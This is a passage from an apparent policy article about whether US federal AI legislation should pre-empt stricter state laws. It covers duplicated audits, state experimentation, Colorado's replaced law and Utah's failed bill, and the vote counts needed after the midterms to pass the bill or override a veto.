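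The worry about future laws is more reasonable. If ten states each required a separate annual audit, five frontier developers would need 50 audits a year from an understaffed profession, and most of the work would be repetition. States could prevent this by accepting one another's audits. Congress could also require them to accept a federal audit wherever it covers the same ground, while leaving them free to ask further questions.

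### The case for letting states go further

States acted while Congress did not, and federal legislators drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois when they wrote the June draft's rules for frontier developers. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose different approaches give Congress examples to build on. If Illinois finds that its auditors miss serious faults, other states can write better rules before Congress makes the same mistake nationally.

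States can also undo their own AI rules. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Supporters of pre-emption can fairly say that companies had to prepare for a law that then changed. But a state can repeal a bad rule for its own residents, whereas under a permanent federal ceiling every state would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

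Fiefia's own bill shows that the dispute doesn't simply follow party lines. It would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary and plans to bring the bill back. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to the division in section 9(b). His bill deals partly with those risks, so his position makes most sense if states may act until Congress does.

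Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts between state and federal law. This would give companies nearly uniform rules without a broad ban on state rules. It would also cost them more than the July bill, since they would have to meet the strictest standards everywhere.

### After the midterm elections

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need at least 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives.

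A veto is a serious possibility. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, and Trump has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. A federal ceiling, which would block stricter state rules, gives him a reason to accept federal duties he might otherwise reject. Trahan's floor would let states go further, which removes much of that reason but makes the bill easier for Democrats to support.

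Wiblin, who wants much stronger controls, thinks an AI bill could probably win 60 Senate votes but doubts that Congress would override a veto of strong rules. He sees more hope for narrower measures, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection, or for provisions in spending and defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto. Opponents of state regulation can also attach provisions to such bills. In November 2025, House Republicans considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill.

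In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House floor vote in December. If H.R. 9925 doesn't become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and a company that rejects a federal floor in 2027 may face more state laws stricter than that floor by the time Congress offers another deal.
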